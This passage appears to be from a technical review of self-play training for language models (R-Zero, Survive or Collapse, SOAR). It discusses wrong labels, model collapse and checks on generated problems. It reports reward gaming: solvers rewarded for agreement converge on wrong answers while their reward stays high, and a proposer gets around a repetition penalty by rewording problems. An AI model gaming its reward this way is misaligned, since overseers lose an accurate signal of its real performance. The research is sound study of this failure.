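| 4B, separate models | 2 | 56.2% | +0.38 |
| 4B, separate models | 3 | 48.8% | +0.68 |
| 4B, one model | 2 | 46.6% | −0.36 |
| 4B, separate models | 4 | 42.2% | −2.60 |
| 4B, one model | 4 | 33.8% | −1.68 |
| 4B, one model | 3 | 32.6% | −1.38 |

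The 4B model improved in every round where at least 48.8% of the labels were correct, and got worse in every round where 46.6% or fewer were. These results are consistent with a threshold just below 50%. But changes of less than a point could easily be chance, and the proposer, the solver and the problems also changed between rounds. Any other factor that got worse over time would produce a similar pattern.

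Other evidence also suggests that wrong labels are only part of the problem. The 4B model that Yang and colleagues trained on real problems still improved when only 30% of its labels were correct. The comparison with R-Zero's solver is biased toward that view, however, because their model started untrained and had easy gains to make, while the solver had already made them.

Huang and colleagues propose a form of model collapse as another cause. A model that trains only on its own output can lose variety or amplify its existing biases, and each round then starts from a narrower model. They cite earlier research on this effect but did not measure it in R-Zero.

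Their experiment with the repetition penalty gives some indirect support. Without the penalty, the solver's average fell by 2.42 points in general reasoning and 3.31 in mathematics, where the loss was almost twice that from removing the agreement filter. The penalty is also easy to get around. It compares wording within one batch, so the proposer can reword the same kind of problem or repeat it in the next batch. That may be how a few types of problem came to dominate the later rounds in *Questioning the Questions*.

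Most problems were also invalid by then, so R-Zero's decline could come from wrong labels, repetitive problems, invalid problems or some combination. Its experiments do not separate these causes.

### What happens without a check on the problems

*Survive or Collapse* tested the effect of invalid problems directly. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was both proposer and solver. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer wrote Python programs, the solver predicted their outputs, and a program entered the training data only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice.

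The researchers switched this check on and off. They also varied whether the rewards depended on the truth, meaning the program's actual output:

- A solver rewarded for truth had to match that output. A solver rewarded for agreement earned the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so if all 16 agreed, each earned 1.
- The proposer earned more when fewer of the solver's attempts matched the reference answer. This was either the program's actual output or the proposer's own prediction of it.

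A repeat of the experiment used a small formal language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(x, ADD(x, y)) is 5 when x is 2 and y is 3. Every valid expression has exactly one result, so no problem can be ambiguous. The untrained model scored about 14% on the Python test and 53% on the formal language.

| Check | Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python | Formal language |
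|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Actual output | Truth | 71% | 61% |
| On | Actual output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own prediction | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Actual output | Truth | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own prediction | Truth | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Actual output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own prediction | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the check on, the solver learned Python almost as well when rewarded for agreement among its own answers as when rewarded for matching the program's actual output. Every Python run collapsed without the check, even when both rewards used the actual output. The formal-language test had only 150 problems, so its smaller differences could be due to chance.

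The Python runs collapsed for two reasons. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers, and within about 200 updates their reward was near its maximum while their true accuracy was near zero. When solvers were rewarded for correct answers, the proposer filled the training data with programs that have no stable output. For example, Python can print a set of words in a different order each time it runs, so a solver cannot predict which order the system stored. The formal language has no such programs, and solvers rewarded for correct answers in that language stayed close to their starting level.

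*Survive or Collapse* concludes that a strict check is enough to keep training stable whatever the reward. That seems too strong. The problems in DAPO are real and have definite answers, yet the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on them still collapsed. The runs in *Survive or Collapse* may have been too short to show a collapse. They lasted at most 700 updates of 8 problems each, or 5,600 problems in total, while the DAPO run peaked only after at least 6,400. The *Survive or Collapse* runs also used a larger penalty for moving away from the original model. Sound problems clearly help, but they may only delay a collapse that comes from rewarding agreement.

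**A leaky check.** The researchers also let each program that failed the check into the training data with a fixed probability, using agreement rewards:

- At 5%, test accuracy hardly changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. But the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44.
- At 20%, test accuracy was still 65.1%.
- At 40%, it was 0.4%.

The collapse did not show up in the average score on a broader set of tests. At 40%, that average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%. Researchers who judge a self-improving system by a benchmark average could miss the same kind of failure.

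Timing may matter too. In one run, the researchers kept the check strict for 150 updates and then let in 5% of the failed programs. After 500 updates, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under a strict check. This is puzzling because letting in 5% from the start did almost no harm. Either a late change is more disruptive or results vary a lot between runs.

A strict check can limit the supply of new training problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training data, mainly because few were still suitably difficult for the solver. Learning was fast for the first 160 updates, slowed as the solver reused old problems, and stopped at around update 440. Loosening the check did not help because the extra programs it let in were bad.

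### Why a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse

*Survive or Collapse* reports that a proposer that learned from the programs' actual outputs made the solver collapse sooner in Python when the check was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement. The paper calls this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox", since one would expect such a proposer to make training safer.

The proposed explanation is that this proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts can agree more easily. The solver gets no reward for correct answers, so the proposer's information about which answers are correct never reaches it. Clean programs only help the solver learn faster that agreement is rewarded.

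The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The same paper argues elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous programs, which would predict the opposite. In the formal language, the solver's final score was also higher when the proposer used actual outputs (38% compared with 18%). There is stronger evidence that giving the proposer actual outputs does not protect a solver that trains on agreement.

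### SOAR: useful problems with mostly wrong answers

The strongest evidence that correct answers can matter less comes from SOAR. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) used this system to help a model learn from problems it could not solve. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and kept only problems that it failed in all 128 attempts, which left 359 MATH problems for training and 360 for testing. Training directly on such problems teaches the model little, because almost no attempt earns the reward for a correct answer.

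The proposer writes easier problems as stepping stones, together with their answers. It never sees the hard problems. Each step of its training works as follows:

1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 problems.
2. For each set, four copies of the solver train on it for 10 updates.
3. Each copy attempts a sample of 64 hard training problems. The set's reward is the average gain in accuracy over the solver before those 10 updates.
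4. The proposer trains on these rewards, with every problem in a set receiving the same one.

When the average gain over recent steps exceeds one percentage point, SOAR saves the best problem set and continues from an improved solver. A complete run saved 128 to 256 problems.

The researchers then trained new solvers on the saved problems, followed by the hard ones. They compared these with solvers trained only on the hard problems and with solvers that used a different proposer, one rewarded for difficulty. The table gives pass@32, the share of test problems that a solver gets right at least once in 32 attempts, with the standard deviation across runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the problems and answers. Variety is the estimated number of distinct concepts in a set of 128 problems.

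| Problems added to the hard ones | Pass@32 on MATH | Correct answers | Well-posed | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% ± 2.6 | – | – | – |
| From the rival proposer | 14.1% ± 7.5 | 55.5% | 63.5% | 10.8 |
| Saved by SOAR | 18.9% ± 5.3 | 32.8% | 64.6% | 28.3 |
| 128 real MATH problems | 21.8% ± 0.9 | – | – | – |

(The paper's main text gives 63% for the well-posed share of SOAR's problems.)

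Training on SOAR's problems raised pass@32 by 9.3 points over direct training, even though only about a third of the problems had a correct answer. Giving direct training four times as many attempts per problem raised pass@32 by only 2.8 points. SOAR's problems also raised pass@32 from 8.2% to 12.3% on HARP, another set of competition problems.

One of the sound problems is to find the area of a path 1 metre wide around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, and its reference answer, 50 square metres, is correct. An unsound problem is to find "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1). Its reference answer is 2, although nothing in the problem determines x.

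### Why SOAR could tolerate wrong answers

SOAR takes its reference answers from the proposer rather than from a vote among the solver's attempts. A wrong reference answer is therefore less likely to match the solver's most common mistake, and one that matches none of the attempts should do little harm. About half of SOAR's well-posed problems had a correct reference answer, and the solver may have learned mostly from these.

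SOAR also tests each set of problems by its effect on the solver's accuracy on the hard problems, so the proposer would learn to avoid sets full of harmful answers. The wrong answers that remain belong to sets that passed this test, so we can infer little from them about the wrong answers in R-Zero, which never tests whether its problems help.

Learning to format answers probably doesn't explain the gain. The solver earns a small reward for putting any answer in the required box, even a wrong one. But solvers trained only on the hard problems earn the same reward, and they improved much less.

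A higher share of correct answers does not guarantee better training, as the comparison with the rival proposer shows. About 87% of the rival proposer's well-posed problems had a correct answer, probably in part because a problem received no reward if no attempt matched the proposer's answer. However, its problems were far more alike, which fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that a loss of variety contributes to R-Zero's decline.

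The researchers trained three rival proposers, and one of them produced problems that taught the solvers little or nothing. That run lowers the rival's average score and explains much of the large spread in its results. Some of the other rival problem sets worked very well, so SOAR's advantage may be mostly that it is more reliable.

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, a spotlight paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, states in its conference abstract that well-posed problems matter more than correct answers. The experiments do not isolate that effect. SOAR's problems and the rival method's were almost equally well-posed, so well-posedness cannot explain the difference between them. Fewer of the untrained proposer's problems were well-posed (53.6%), and they worked less reliably, but fewer also had correct answers (23.2%). Testing the claim would require training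 on the same problems twice, once with SOAR's answers and once with corrected ones.

Sundaram and colleagues tested only one model, with 3 billion parameters. Even the improved solver got only 1.7% of the hard MATH problems right in a single attempt, up from 0.5%. Training on real problems still worked better on MATH, although SOAR's generated problems did about as well on HARP as 128 real MATH problems. Each SOAR run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, because computing every reward requires training several solvers.

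SOAR also depends on real problems with known answers. These problems determine the proposer's reward, and the new solvers train on them after the stepping stones. A system such as R-Zero, which has no real problems, could not calculate this reward. If it replaced the known answers with its own majority votes, a set of problems could earn a high reward by making the solver more consistent without making it more accurate.
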